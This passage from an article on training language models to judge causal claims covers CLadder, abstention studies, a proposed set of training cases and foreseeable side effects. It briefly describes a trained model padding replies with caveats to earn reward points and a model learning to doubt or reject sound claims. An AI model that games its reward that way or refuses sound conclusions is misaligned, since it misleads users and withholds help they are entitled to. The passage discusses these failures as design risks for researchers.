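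The invented CLadder question shows both the problem and a partial solution. Suppose 27% of the small firms that use the feature leave, instead of 24%. If every firm used it, 20.4% would leave, compared with 19.3% if none did, so the correct answer becomes yes. A model that compares only the first two figures in the question still answers no and gets no reward. Training sets need many such questions. Chang and Geng propose rewarding the causal reasoning itself, but they have tested that reward only in a simulation and have not yet trained a language model with it.

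### Calculation and caution

Unlike the CLadder question, the manager's message doesn't include a description of what affects what, or an assurance that nothing else matters. As Okumura points out, CLadder supplies all the information needed, so it measures whether a model can carry out a calculation. An assistant also has to notice when information is missing, and to commit to an answer when nothing important is missing.

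Most of the training studies leave this out by design. Chen and colleagues tell the model to imagine a world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". Vashishtha and colleagues assume throughout that there are no unobserved confounders. Heavy training on such questions might teach a model to treat the variables it is given as a complete list, which would be a mistake with the manager's table, but none of these studies tests for this.

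More skilled models would not necessarily be more cautious either, since the models in Okumura's experiment could name the flaws they left out of their advice.

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing caution. They removed two necessary facts from each question and checked whether the model answered that information was missing. The model trained with reinforcement learning was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% after the warm-up alone. But the prompt included an instruction to answer "LACK_CONDITION" if the information was insufficient, and few users would offer that option.

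A model may need an explicit instruction to admit that a question has no answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on general questions, half of which came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when there was no answer. When the instruction was removed from the test, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Its refusals depended on the wording of the prompt rather than on a general ability to recognize missing information.

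*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model to do something very like informed refusal. When a question is unanswerable, the model must decline to guess and then ask a useful question or name the missing information. It learns from written examples and then through reinforcement learning. The questions are general, so the skill may not carry over to causal ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to abstain in one subject often fail to abstain in others, and that later fine-tuning can weaken the ability.

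A search of preprints found no study that trains models to give informed refusals to causal questions. The search didn't cover training models to resist pressure on such questions, so studies of that may exist.

### What a training set for the behaviour would need

To teach the behaviour, a developer could write several versions of each case, so that no single habit works in all of them. Here is a possible set based on the manager's company.

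| The user's message | A good reply | Habit it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| The original table, with "Does the feature keep customers?" | Says the effect is probably small and gives the one-point gap | Accepting the raw gap |
| The lottery result, with the same question | Says yes, by about four points | Doubting everything |
| "Users leave half as often. Does the feature keep them?" | Doesn't endorse the claim, suggests firm size as an explanation and asks for a breakdown | Refusing without saying what is missing |
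| The original table, with "Write a plan for the $50,000 training program" | Warns that the effect may be too small, then helps | Being careful only when asked about causes |
| The original table, then "Our sales team is certain it works" | Keeps its answer and asks what the team saw | Giving in to pressure |
| The original table, then the lottery result | Changes its answer | Sticking to an answer regardless |

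The messages should sound like real users, who seldom mention confounders or invite the assistant to decline. A few prompts could explicitly tell the assistant to be careful, but the test must include many that don't, given what happened when the "I don't know" instruction was removed.

The mix of cases also matters. Fewer than a fifth of the claims in Corr2Cause are valid, and training on that balance would favor a model that rejects too many claims. The sound claims should come from good observational studies as well as lotteries, or the model may learn to look for the word "random".

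Labels are the hardest part. For simulated data, the developer knows the true effect. For real cases, a randomized trial can supply it, as in the drug studies. Many cases have no trial, so their labels should record what the evidence supports, not whether the claim is true. Two experts should label each of these cases separately, and the developer should either drop the cases they can't agree on or use them to teach the model to express doubt.

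The reward could combine the rubric and the abstention threshold from the grading studies. Yu and colleagues' results suggest first training the model on a small number of well-written replies, so that it has some good reasoning to build on before the rewards begin. Nobody knows how many cases the model would need to learn this behaviour, but Chen and colleagues needed 3,500 questions to teach a much narrower skill.

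The test cases should differ from the training cases in subject, wording and study design. The fine-tuned models of 2023 would have looked excellent if Jin and colleagues hadn't reworded the questions. The developer should also compare the trained model with an untrained one that has a careful system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* recommends such instructions, which require far fewer resources than training. Recursive Causal Audit, which changes answers without training, would be another useful comparison.

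### Foreseeable side effects

The most obvious risk is that the model learns to doubt all causal claims. If training penalizes it more for endorsing a bad claim than for rejecting a good one, it may start to doubt even claims based on lotteries, which assign treatment at random. The developer should track how often the model accepts sound claims throughout training and stop if that rate drops.

Formulaic caveats are harder to catch. If firm size is the confounder in most of the business cases, the model may learn to mention it every time. Some cases should rule out firm size, for instance with a table in which large firms make up 30% of users and 30% of non-users. A reply that attributes the difference in outcomes between those two groups to firm size is wrong, and the reward should count it as a false statement.

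Replies will probably also get longer, because each caveat is another chance to earn points. Adjusting the reward for length takes care, because the same 2025 experiments that tested the "I don't know" instruction found that penalizing replies with few claims could make a model wordier and less accurate late in training. Other penalties gave steadier results but shorter replies. A fixed word limit would be a crude solution for causal answers, since the right length depends on the stakes.

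The model could also apply its new habits to questions that don't need them, such as why a program crashes. A training set should include plenty of these ordinary questions, with short, direct answers.
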